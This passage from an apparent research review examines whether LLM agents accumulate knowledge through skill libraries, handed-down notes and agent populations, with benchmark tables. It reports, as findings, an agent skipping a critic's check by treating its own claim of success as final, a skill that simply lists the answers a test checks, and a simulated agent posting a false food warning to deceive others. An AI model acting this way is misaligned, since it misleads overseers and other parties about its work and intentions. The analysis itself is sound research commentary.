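The February version also tested self-written skills. In five of the seven combinations, Li and colleagues told the agent to write down relevant procedures before it started on the task. These agents scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points, while GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. (The published averages, 24.3% without skills and 21.0% with self-written ones, suggest a larger loss, but the 24.3% includes two combinations that never wrote skills. The five that did averaged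 22.3% without them.)

In the current version, one session is told to write the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then receives only the finished skills. The losses were larger under this stricter procedure.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
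| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

To find the causes, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up the time needed for the task. One agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The agent then ran out of time before the second session could deliver anything.

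Other skills contained mistakes stated as fact. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them. Both later sessions ran the script without questioning it and gave an answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens this example. The clearest success isn't evidence of learning either, because the self-written skill listed the exact components at fault and the labels that the test would check. It supplied the answers to that task and would have been useless for any other.

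These findings don't fully explain the losses. An agent that never opens its skills should do about as well as an agent without any, so unread skills can't explain an 11-point drop in Codex. The Claude Code agents even used a higher effort setting with self-written skills than without them. Until someone finds the cause, the size of the loss is better evidence about this procedure than about how well models write skills.

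Both versions also omit learning from attempts at the task, which seems to be the most important part of Voyager's loop. The agents wrote their skills before trying the task, so they could record only what the model already knew or could see by looking around. In the shop, the agent would be writing the payment skill before running any payment tests. The result is good evidence against asking a model to write itself a manual in advance, but we can infer little from it about an agent that learns from its failures.

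### Revision after a failed test

In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents such failures to learn from. In their system, SkillPlumber, an agent starts with a skill that its own model wrote in advance. If the agent fails the task, a second agent reads the record of the run and revises the skill, and a fresh agent tries again. This can happen up to five times, stopping at the first success. The second agent is told that the run failed and gets some feedback from the test, but never sees the test's code or the expected answers.

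A failed run doesn't show whether an instruction was wrong or the agent ignored it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a skill includes the instruction to report a total in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is needed, and fails. The currency rule was right and only needed to state that it applies even when all orders share one currency, so rewriting it from scratch would miss the problem. SkillPlumber therefore has a model label every instruction as followed, not followed, or irrelevant to the run. These labels are called coverage, after the programming term for which lines of code a test has executed.

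The table shows how many tasks each method solved, out of 207 from three collections. SkillRevise is an earlier method that diagnoses each failed run as a whole.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| Skill written in advance | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| SkillRevise | 124 | 128 | 105 |
| SkillPlumber | 143 | 146 | 134 |

Repeated attempts alone account for half or more of SkillPlumber's apparent gain on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The three models solved 35, 34 and 30 tasks with the skill written in advance, and 59, 54 and 54 with SkillPlumber. When Tan and colleagues ran the same skill five more times without revising it, the models solved 48, 44 and 45 tasks at least once.

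The rest of SkillPlumber's gain seems real, at least with GPT-5.5. Tan and colleagues took the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its original skill and ran the final skills three more times without further changes. SkillPlumber's skills solved an average of 22.0 tasks per run, compared with 7.0 for the unrevised skills. SkillRevise had solved 17 during its revisions, but its final skills solved only 7.3 per run, about the same as the unrevised skills. When a system stops revising at its first success, that success can easily be due to luck rather than a better skill.

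Without the coverage labels, SkillPlumber recovered 19 of the 52 tasks instead of 24. In the repeated runs, the difference was 5.0 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7, so the labels probably help, but the size of their effect is uncertain. The labels changed which instructions the reviser edited. In the first round, it edited 52% of those the agent had not followed, compared with 25% without labels.

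SkillPlumber also tries to accumulate lessons across tasks. After every three tasks, another agent reads the diagnoses and updates a shared library with general advice on how to find faults and edit skills, which later revisers can consult. Removing this library changed the number of recovered tasks by only one, so the improvement came from working on each task's own skill, and lessons from earlier tasks made almost no measurable difference.

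The SkillsBench result therefore still holds for skills that models write in advance, which again helped little. Agents with these skills solved between two fewer and five more of the 207 tasks than agents with no skill. Revision improved the skills once the agents had a reliable verdict on their work, but the verdict came from the same test later used for scoring. Tan and colleagues chose this design deliberately, for skills that are reused on the same task. The design can't show whether a skill revised after one payment method fails will help with the next one.

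### Libraries that agents build by themselves

SimSkill did face new tasks. It ran for about 80 hours over five days, mostly with Claude Opus 5 as its model, and grew from 5 skills and 10 pages of knowledge to 150 skills and 153 pages. During this time, its feedback came from the simulator's output and the critic's reading of that output, with no outside test of its work.

Liu and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to three other models. They compared the results with those of the same models in plain Claude Code, on two sets of 40 tasks not used in the learning. On the easier set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 34 solved tasks to 38 and Qwen3.7-Max from 13 to 23. On the harder set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 19 to 27 and Qwen3.7-Max from 0 to 2. GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer on the easier set and the same number on the harder one. Across the three models and both sets, SimSkill solved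 23 more tasks in 240 attempts, a gain of about 10 percentage points.

SimSkill also adds a critic and several rounds of work, which could help even without a library. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the easier set.

| Solved out of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
| SimSkill without memory | 34 | 16 |
| With knowledge pages only | 35 | 19 |
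| With skills only | 37 | 20 |
| With both | 38 | 23 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved only when memory was added. Of the ten extra tasks Qwen3.7-Max completed, seven came from memory and three from the surrounding procedure. Neighbouring rows differ by at most three tasks, which is too little to trust on a set of this size, as Liu and Han's reruns of software tasks showed. The conditions rank in the same order for both models, apart from one tie, which makes a real benefit from the library more likely. Liu and colleagues didn't run this breakdown on the harder set, so part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of eight tasks there may come from the critic.

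Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the library and, in a separate session, gave the main verdicts on which answers were correct. A second judge, GLM-5.2, scored the harder set from 0 to 1 and mostly agreed. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro an average of 0.94 with SimSkill and 0.89 without, though the median was slightly lower with SimSkill. The library may have helped because it contained five days of experience, or because it passed some of a strong model's knowledge to other models. Telling these apart would require having Claude Opus 5 write 150 skills without using the simulator, then comparing the two libraries. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether Claude Opus 5 does better with its own library.

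Despite these doubts, SimSkill is the best evidence here that an agent can write skills that help on other tasks without a person correcting them. Traffic simulation suits the method because the simulator exposes many mistakes immediately and checking a result is usually easier than producing it. The method may work less well where errors take months to appear or where only a person can recognise them.

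*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence of accumulation. The CASCADE system writes code for problems in chemistry and materials science. On 116 such tasks, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with GPT-5, compared with 35.4% when the same model could write and run its code only once. Huang and colleagues switched off all memory tools for this test, so nothing carried over between tasks. The gain came from searching the web, reading software packages and correcting errors within a single task. A simpler baseline that could search and debug reached 89.7% with GPT-5, 3.6 points less than CASCADE, although the average gap across nine models was 17.5 points. In most cases, CASCADE's tools for examining its own code and errors alone improved results more than ordinary search and debugging combined.

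In a demonstration of CASCADE's memory, the agent was computing the voltage of a battery material when a scientist told it to derive one crystal structure from another instead of fetching it from a database. The agent stored the advice, retrieved it in a new conversation, and extended the calculation to four simulation models. This shows that a correction can persist and support further work, but not how much the memory contributed, because there was no comparison run without the stored advice.

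*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a skill to memory. Its skills are routines for deciding what to record from a long conversation, and it starts with four simple ones: insert, update, delete and skip. A small network picks the routines for each stretch of text, and a language model applies them. Every 100 training steps, another model reviews the worst failures and changes the routines, making at most three edits. If results get worse, the system returns to the best earlier set of routines. The feedback is again reliable, since it comes from testing the resulting memory on questions with known answers.

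Zhang and colleagues report better results than eight baselines, which include answering without memory and several memory systems with fixed, hand-designed rules. But training changes the weights of the network that picks the routines, while the language models stay fixed, so any improvement over the baselines combines the effects of better routines and a better-trained selector. SkillRL (2026) trains the agent's own model by reinforcement learning while its skill library develops. Its results therefore can't show what a library does for a frozen model unless the researchers also test the library with the original weights.

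### How a store goes wrong

Errors spread when an agent relies on an earlier mistake in a later task. SimSkill's critic is supposed to prevent this, but during development the agent often treated its own report of success as the end of the task and skipped the critic, so unchecked experience could enter the library. Liu and colleagues added explicit reminders, but a weaker model, Claude Haiku, still sometimes skipped the check. They suggest enforcing such steps with ordinary code, because a model may not always follow written instructions.

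Reusing a skill can also expose an error. One of SimSkill's older scripts for downloading maps failed on any area west of Greenwich, where longitudes are negative. The fault appeared only when the agent reused the script for a task about reconstructing traffic from GPS records. The agent then repaired the script and updated the skill, but until then the error could have affected any other skill that depended on it. Liu and colleagues don't report how many later tasks such errors spoiled. SkillFlow, the benchmark of agents that revise their own skills, did find that incorrect early skills caused lasting harm.

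Correct records can also go out of date, for example when a script is renamed or a new version of a program expects its settings in a different order. During its five days, SimSkill made 54 maintenance passes to look for such changes, merge duplicates and remove entries that newer ones had replaced. Liu and colleagues never ran the system without these passes, so it is unknown how they affected later performance, and five days is too short for many records to go out of date. A direct test would freeze a library, update the software it describes, and measure how success falls with the age of the skills, but none of the experiments in this section does this.

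An agent may also fail to find or use a good record. The same 87 sets of human-written skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Claude Code and by 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their makers' harnesses than in OpenHands. The skills were identical, so the difference must lie in how each harness presents them or in what the models learned to expect. Li and colleagues observed that some agents acknowledged a skill but did not use it. In SimSkill, ordinary file search worked well for about 300 entries, but Liu and colleagues expect a library of tens of thousands to need a better index.

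The effects of conflicting advice and crowding are hard to separate because both increase with the amount of text. On SkillsBench, agents gained 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. They gained 21.5 points on tasks with skill texts of moderate length and 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest texts.

These figures compare different tasks, so the tasks that came with many long skills may have been harder to help with. Li and colleagues also list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, beyond which the oldest part of the session disappeared. A long skill takes up a larger share of that window than of the much larger windows in many products. To measure crowding properly, researchers would add irrelevant skills to the same task a few at a time. They would measure conflict by adding a skill that contradicts an existing one while keeping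 the total length the same.

### Performance as a library grows

A library should become more useful as it grows. The obvious test is to save copies of it at several sizes and give each copy the same new tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only the final library and left this comparison to future work, so we don't know whether SimSkill's last 50 skills added as much as its first 50, or whether they helped at all. The closest results come from two studies described earlier. In the robot-programming study SEAR, the library hurt performance at first and helped later. In *Speculate with Memory*, the helper model's guesses improved as it stored more episodes.

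Even a rising curve wouldn't show that skills build on one another, because a collection of unrelated skills also covers more tasks as it grows. SimSkill's records offer better evidence. Its skill for reconstructing traffic from GPS records combines existing procedures for importing road networks, estimating demand and analysing output, and the predictive traffic lights also drew on earlier skills. In both cases, the later skill depended on earlier ones and led the agent to improve some of them, as a ratchet requires.

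But Liu and colleagues selected these cases, and they don't show that the agent would have failed without the earlier skills. One could test this by running the same sequence of tasks twice, once with the agent's whole library and once with only the few skills it started with, so that no new skill could build on another. If the later skills written with the full library worked better on new tasks, the difference would measure accumulation directly.

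### Other models and stronger models

Written skills can transfer from one model to another. In SkillsBench, the same human-written skills helped all 15 models, and SimSkill's library helped two of the three models that received it. To test whether revised skills transfer, Tan and colleagues took the skills that SkillPlumber had revised with GPT-5.5 on the 52 difficult tasks and gave them unchanged to other models.

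| Solved out of 52 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own unrevised skills | 9 | 9 |
| Skills revised with GPT-5.5 | 17 | 18 |
| Skills revised with the model itself | 26 | 22 |

About half or more of the benefit transferred. The rest may depend on how each model follows instructions, since a reviser that revises based on GPT-5.5's behavior will clarify the points GPT-5.5 fails to follow. Each figure comes from a single run per task, and the models revising for themselves could also stop after a lucky success. The true gap between the last two rows may therefore be smaller.

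If better models make skills unnecessary, a shop that builds up a library is investing in something that the next release will replace. SkillsBench offers some evidence on this. Because a model that already solves half the tasks has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculate a normalized gain,

g = (success with skills − success without) / (1 − success without)

which is the gain as a share of the largest gain possible. The table shows seven of the models, all in OpenHands.

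| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

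The strongest model still gained almost 16 points, and the weakest gained the least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 gained less from skills than the older Claude Opus 4.7, while MiniMax M3 gained more than the older MiniMax M2.7. Skills may help models of middling ability most, if some models are too weak to use them and others are strong enough to manage without them. These results fit that idea only loosely, since GPT-5.5 gained more than several weaker models.

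Skills can also substitute for a better model. MiniMax M2.7 with skills solved 34.9% of the tasks, more than MiniMax M3 or GLM 5.1 solved without them. Using skills doesn't always save money. With SimSkill's library, the median cost of an easier task rose from $0.49 to $0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen3.7-Max. GLM-5.2 solved no more tasks with the library than without it, but on the easier tasks it cost about 31% less per task and took about half the time.

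A skill's contents probably matter more than the model's general strength. A better model may work out how to schedule jobs in a factory, but it can't deduce an undocumented quirk in a data file. REM's results, in which stored documents hurt the two strongest models, suggest that some material that helps weaker models harms stronger ones. A library's owner could check for this with every new model by removing one skill at a time and rerunning the tasks that use it. This would also reveal skills that still work but only repeat what the new model already knows. Deleting them would leave more of the context window for facts that no model could guess.

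## Experiments with chains and populations of agents

A skill library passes word for word from one session to the next, but an agent that takes over unfinished work usually gets only a short summary. If eight agents work in turn on a partly understood fault in the shop's payment system, the eighth may know much more than the first, or hardly any more. Psychologists studied this kind of handoff in people long before language models existed.

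### Transmission chains

In a transmission chain, each participant does the same task and passes something on to the next. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change when people reproduce them repeatedly.

Change along a chain counts as a ratchet only if later participants do better because of what they inherited. One test is to compare them with a participant who inherits nothing. A stricter test is to compare them with a single learner who gets as much practice as all the chain's members combined. If that learner does better, the chain is losing knowledge at its handoffs even while it improves.

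In theory a chain need not lose anything. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an idea from Beppu and Griffiths called posterior passing. Each learner g holds beliefs about some unknown quantity θ, sees new evidence D_g, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the pieces of evidence are independent given θ,

p(θ | D₁, …, D_g) ∝ p(D_g | θ) × p(θ | D₁, …, D_g₋₁)

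The last factor is what the previous learner believed after seeing all the earlier evidence. A learner who inherits that belief in full can infer as much as one who saw all the evidence directly. Suppose eight people each draw ten balls from an urn, putting each ball back. If they pass on a running count of red and white, the eighth person has the benefit of 80 draws. If they pass on only "mostly red", the eighth person has ten draws and a rough idea of the earlier results. An agent's summary at the end of a session is often closer to "mostly red" than to a running count.

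### People who inherit a message

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games with two lives per game and was told only which keys to use. From the second generation on, players first read a message from the previous player. Afterwards they wrote their own in a text box that already contained the inherited message, which they could keep, edit or delete. Part of their pay depended on how well the next player did.

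First-generation players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. The median message grew from two sentences to six. Better players changed the messages more, and about 80% of the edits were additions. The messages also helped the chains recover from weak players. Sometimes a person failed the first level of a game that earlier players had finished, but their advice often stayed in the message, and the next player could finish the game.

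The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier experiment who played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after roughly the same number of lives. Chains were also slow to learn the games that individuals learned slowly, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of learning curves. This suggests that people lose little by handing a game over to the next player, though the groups differed in other ways. Solitary players restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new generation began the game again, which if anything held the chains back. Tessler and colleagues also note that unlimited lives may encourage people to explore differently, and that an editable message is itself a kind of ratchet.

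*Language and Experience* (2025) ran similar chains with a computational model of learning for ten generations. Performance rose in every game that the model had not mastered in the first generation, but in two games a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one. One was a puzzle in which a single wrong push could block all further progress, even for a player who knew the rules.

### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

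Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted the design to language models and made it possible to check what each message contained. The agents play in 56 small text-based worlds whose rules they must discover. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts an operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. Four completions win the game. The agent isn't told any of these rules and can only observe when lamps change and when it loses a life.

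Each life is capped at between 13 and 60 moves. Five marks on the screen show progress, and the score is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives always use different versions. A memorised route is therefore useless to the next agent, unlike the remembered dangers in Fox and colleagues' NetHack experiment. Made-up names keep the model from recalling anything relevant from its training.

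Each world has a designer's note that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, won 95.8% of its lives with these notes and 0.6% without them. An agent that fails therefore lacks knowledge rather than the ability to act on it, and that knowledge fits in 300 characters. Such notes aren't easy to write, though, and several that contained every rule failed this check until someone reworded them.

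Liu compared six conditions. A record here means the screens and actions of a life, without the agent's reasoning.

| Condition | Who plays | What the player receives | What the writer of the next note sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent, one life | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | Eight agents, one life each | The previous 300-character note | That note and the life just played |
| Compaction relay | Eight agents, one life each | The previous 300-character note | The same, plus the records of all earlier lives |
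| Record relay | Eight agents, one life each | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | One agent, eight lives | Its whole history | No note |
| Oracle | One agent, one life | The designer's note | No note |

The next table gives the average scores, counting only lives 5 to 8 for Relay and Memory. The last column shows how many lives a single agent with memory needed to match the eighth agent in a Relay chain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played 31 of the 56 worlds, and the other models played all of them.

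| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Loss (Memory − Relay) | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
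| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

All six models did better in a chain than with no note, and on average the chains were still improving in the eighth life. But knowledge accumulated slowly. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent does in four lives, and for the other two, about as far as a single agent does in 2.5 and 3 lives. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was not passed on in the notes. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the later agents in a chain won 57% of their lives, while the agent with memory won 74%.

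The loss was largest in worlds that a model could only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds that its memory agent had solved within two lives, 0.62 marks in the 20 solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 solved later or never. But a model that can't work out a world even with its full history has little to pass on, so the weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest models solved easily. These results suggest that a better model would move the problem to harder tasks rather than remove it.

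### Where the knowledge is lost

Relay differs from Memory in three ways. A new agent plays each life, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each note summarises an earlier summary. The two intermediate conditions separate these effects. Let M, F, C and R stand for the average scores in Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F measures the loss from changing the agent, since the players in both conditions have every earlier screen and action. F − C measures the loss from compressing the record once. C − R measures the loss from compressing it repeatedly, because the two chains have the same length limit and differ only in what the writer can see.

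Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 in Memory, 4.29 in Record relay, 3.47 in Compaction relay and 1.65 in Relay, so its loss of 2.59 marks breaks down as follows:

- changing the agent: 4.24 − 4.29 = −0.05
- one compression: 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82
- repeated compression: 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82

An agent that reads the full record does about as well as one that experienced the events itself. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.57 to 0.53, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Repeated compression accounts for 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-5.6 Terra it accounts for only 40%, and a single compression causes about as much loss, perhaps because a weaker model summarises a long record less well.

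Picking the worlds with the largest losses may exaggerate the effect of repeated compression, because worlds where the Relay chains were unlucky are more likely to be picked. Across all 56 worlds, where this problem doesn't arise, letting the writer see the full record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

### Why the record helped more than new instructions

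Changing the instructions for writing notes improved scores slightly or not at all. On the same ten worlds, Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, as Tessler's players had done, and the score rose from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open gave 1.57. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95 and an ordinary note 2.48. With 1,500 characters, notes scored 3.49 when the writer was asked to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain, compared with 3.83 for ordinary notes.

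Liu explains this by the difference between conclusions and evidence. In the world with the dials, an agent may see a lamp blink while a dial is at a certain setting. It doesn't know that this matters, so it leaves the observation out of the note. A later agent sees another combination that would reveal the lamp's meaning if compared with the first, but the earlier observation is gone, and no instruction to the later writer can recover it. If the records are still available, the writer can compare the observations and put the rule in the note.

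The contents of the notes support this explanation. Another model read each note and answered questions about the rules of its world. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In the 12 worlds graded for both conditions, late Relay notes contained 24% of the rules, and notes written with access to the records contained 47%. Longer notes probably help for the same reason, since they have room for observations that nobody has explained yet. An ordinary 1,500-character note scored slightly higher than a 300-character note written from the full record (3.83 against 3.47), but a 3,000-character limit brought no further gain.

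Tessler's human chains did about as well as individuals, while Liu's chains of agents did not. This may be because people had two lives each and every generation met the same levels, so a description of a particular route could help the next player. Many of Liu's worlds also take more than one life to understand. The editable message probably doesn't explain the difference, since asking the model to revise its inherited note changed little. People can play Liu's worlds through a graphical interface, so researchers could test whether human chains lose less, but Liu did not.

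Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering. The worlds are small and artificial, the models come from two providers, and the most expensive conditions cover only some worlds and models. A coding agent's successor can also recover much of the missing information from the repository. On the other hand, eight short lives fit in a context window but a year of the shop's sessions would not, so the writer of a summary would have to search the record and might miss the observation that mattered. It still seems sound practical advice to keep the full logs outside the context window and write each new summary from them, not from the last summary. This also applies to compaction. The harness that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 used compaction, but it also preserved the model's reasoning.

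### A population that checks and trains itself

A chain has only one line of descent, so an agent can't compare its inherited note with anyone else's. In a population, agents can check each other's work before anything enters the common store. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built such a system, called POLIS, from small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. It works in rounds:

1. The system generates problems close to the population's current level, and each model proposes solutions independently.
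2. All the other models check each solution, and one rejection is enough to discard it.
3. The models rank the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory.
4. Once 1,024 verified solutions have accumulated, each model trains on them.

Zhuang calls the last step internalisation. It uses LoRA, which trains a model with little compute by adding a small set of adjustable weights. The models are therefore not frozen, and their gains come partly from this training.

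The table gives average scores on four public tests, three in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. The middle column shows the best of six methods that train a model without a population.

| Model | Original model | Best isolated method | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

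POLIS raised the averages by 8.8 to 18.9 points over the original models, but the best isolated method achieved most of that gain without a population. POLIS beat that method by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Even this lead is hard to attribute to the social process, because having every model check every other model's solutions takes a lot of computation, and Zhuang describes no attempt to give all methods the same amount.

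Zhuang also removed one component at a time. The four models average 54.8 with the full system, compared with an original average of 41.5 (calculated from the table).

| Removed component | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Checking by the other models | 37.8 |
| Internalisation | 45.5 |
| Ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| Shared memory | 49.6 |

Without checking, the models ended up with lower scores than they started with, presumably because they were training on each other's mistakes. This is the study's strongest evidence that a filter is part of a ratchet. Without internalisation, the population gained only 4 points instead of 13. Shared solutions may therefore help a little while the weights stay fixed, but removing the training lowered scores more than removing the memory did. Scores on public tests show that the models' mathematical ability grew, and most of that ability would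 survive if the shared memory were deleted, unlike the shop agent's skills.

### Texts that outlive their makers

*TerraLingua* (2026) places twenty agents, all running on one DeepSeek model whose weights stay frozen, on a 50-by-50 grid where they have to find food. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps. Agents can talk to neighbours, give or take energy, and have offspring, which inherit a slightly altered personality. They can also leave texts on the grid, called artifacts, that other agents can read, revise, carry off or destroy. These texts can outlast their makers, so a community can keep knowledge even though all its members die. Each run lasted up to 3,000 steps, and the researchers ran every condition five times.

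The agents left greetings, lists of food locations, plans, resource-sharing schemes and rules. In one run, an agent ordered all beings to report to one cell, others answered with manifestos for freedom, and a later text threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. In another, notes about first encounters developed into a protocol for sharing energy and then a master plan that drew on separate maps of food. Some texts were meant to deceive. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it would have the area to itself.

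A language model outside the world, the "AI Anthropologist", read the logs and judged how new each text was and which earlier texts had influenced it. In the standard condition, the longest line of descent averaged 175 links, but the model rated only about 0.4% of texts medium or high for novelty. Most repeated or slightly varied earlier ones. In a control condition, agents could write texts but couldn't see existing ones, which almost inevitably made lines of descent much shorter. Their texts were also simpler, scoring 0.60 on a measure that combined vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability, against 0.68 in the standard condition.

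None of this shows that the agents became better at living in their world. Populations that couldn't see the texts lasted longer, 2,251 steps on average against 1,671 for those that could. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the agents having less to read at each step. Survival is an imperfect measure of ability, and with five runs per condition, chance could explain much of the difference, but survival is one of the few outcomes here that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Some texts were clearly useful, such as path markers that helped later agents find food. To test whether ability grows, one could put new agents into copies of the world containing the texts from step 100, the texts from step 1,500 or no texts, and compare how much food they gather.

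### Generosity over ten generations

An earlier experiment used a game in which agents gain by being generous to each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave twelve agents 10 units each and paired them in twelve rounds. In each pair, the donor gives up some of its units and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, but a donor can see how its partner recently treated others. If everyone always gives everything away, a pair that starts with 20 units has 30 after the first round, and the total doubles in each of the remaining eleven rounds:

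30 × 2¹¹ / 2 = 30,720 units per agent

An agent that keeps its units while others give does even better, so generosity is risky. After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Only the populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer on average, and only in three of their five runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a population may need a certain amount of initial trust. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed, and GPT-4o became slightly less generous in all five. When donors could also spend their own units to take units away from a recipient, Claude's populations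 did somewhat better. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Strategies also became more elaborate. A first-generation Claude agent began by giving 40% and then followed the average of three recent donations. One in the tenth generation began with 62%, weighted the three donations differently, set limits and punished agents that gave little. It also planned to give more in the final rounds. No agent knew when the game would end, so it could never apply this rule, which is why complexity is a poor sign of improvement here.

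The growing wealth of Claude's populations is a gain for the group, but it mostly reflects a change in behaviour. A donor could have given 62% in the first generation, and whether giving that much benefits the donor depends on what the others do. Nobody tested strategies from later generations against a fixed set of opponents. Vallinder and Hughes also can't rule out that Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, in which case donations would rise even if survivors were chosen at random.

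*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added that missing control in a different task. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, solved arithmetic problems. Reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for every token written. When agents were removed at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it may mean that rewording alone helps.

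The 94% was still significantly higher than the 67%, so selection probably helped. Because arithmetic has right answers, this is clearer evidence of improved performance than the donor game. But agents that wrote more were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82, so selection seems to have favoured instructions that led the model to write out its working, which it may have been able to do from the start.

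### Comparisons with a single agent

The studies differ most in what they compare a group with. In the table, "independent evaluation" means a score that doesn't depend on the judgement of the agents or of another model.

| Study | What later agents inherit | What improved | Independent evaluation | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | An editable message | Levels completed | Yes, game results | People with unlimited lives |
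| Liu | A short note or the full record | Marks reached | Yes, game results | One agent with its whole history |
| Zhuang | Shared solutions and trained weights | Test scores | Yes, public tests | Isolated training, with no stated matching of computation |
| *TerraLingua* | Texts left in the world | Length of lineages and complexity of texts | For survival and text complexity only | None |
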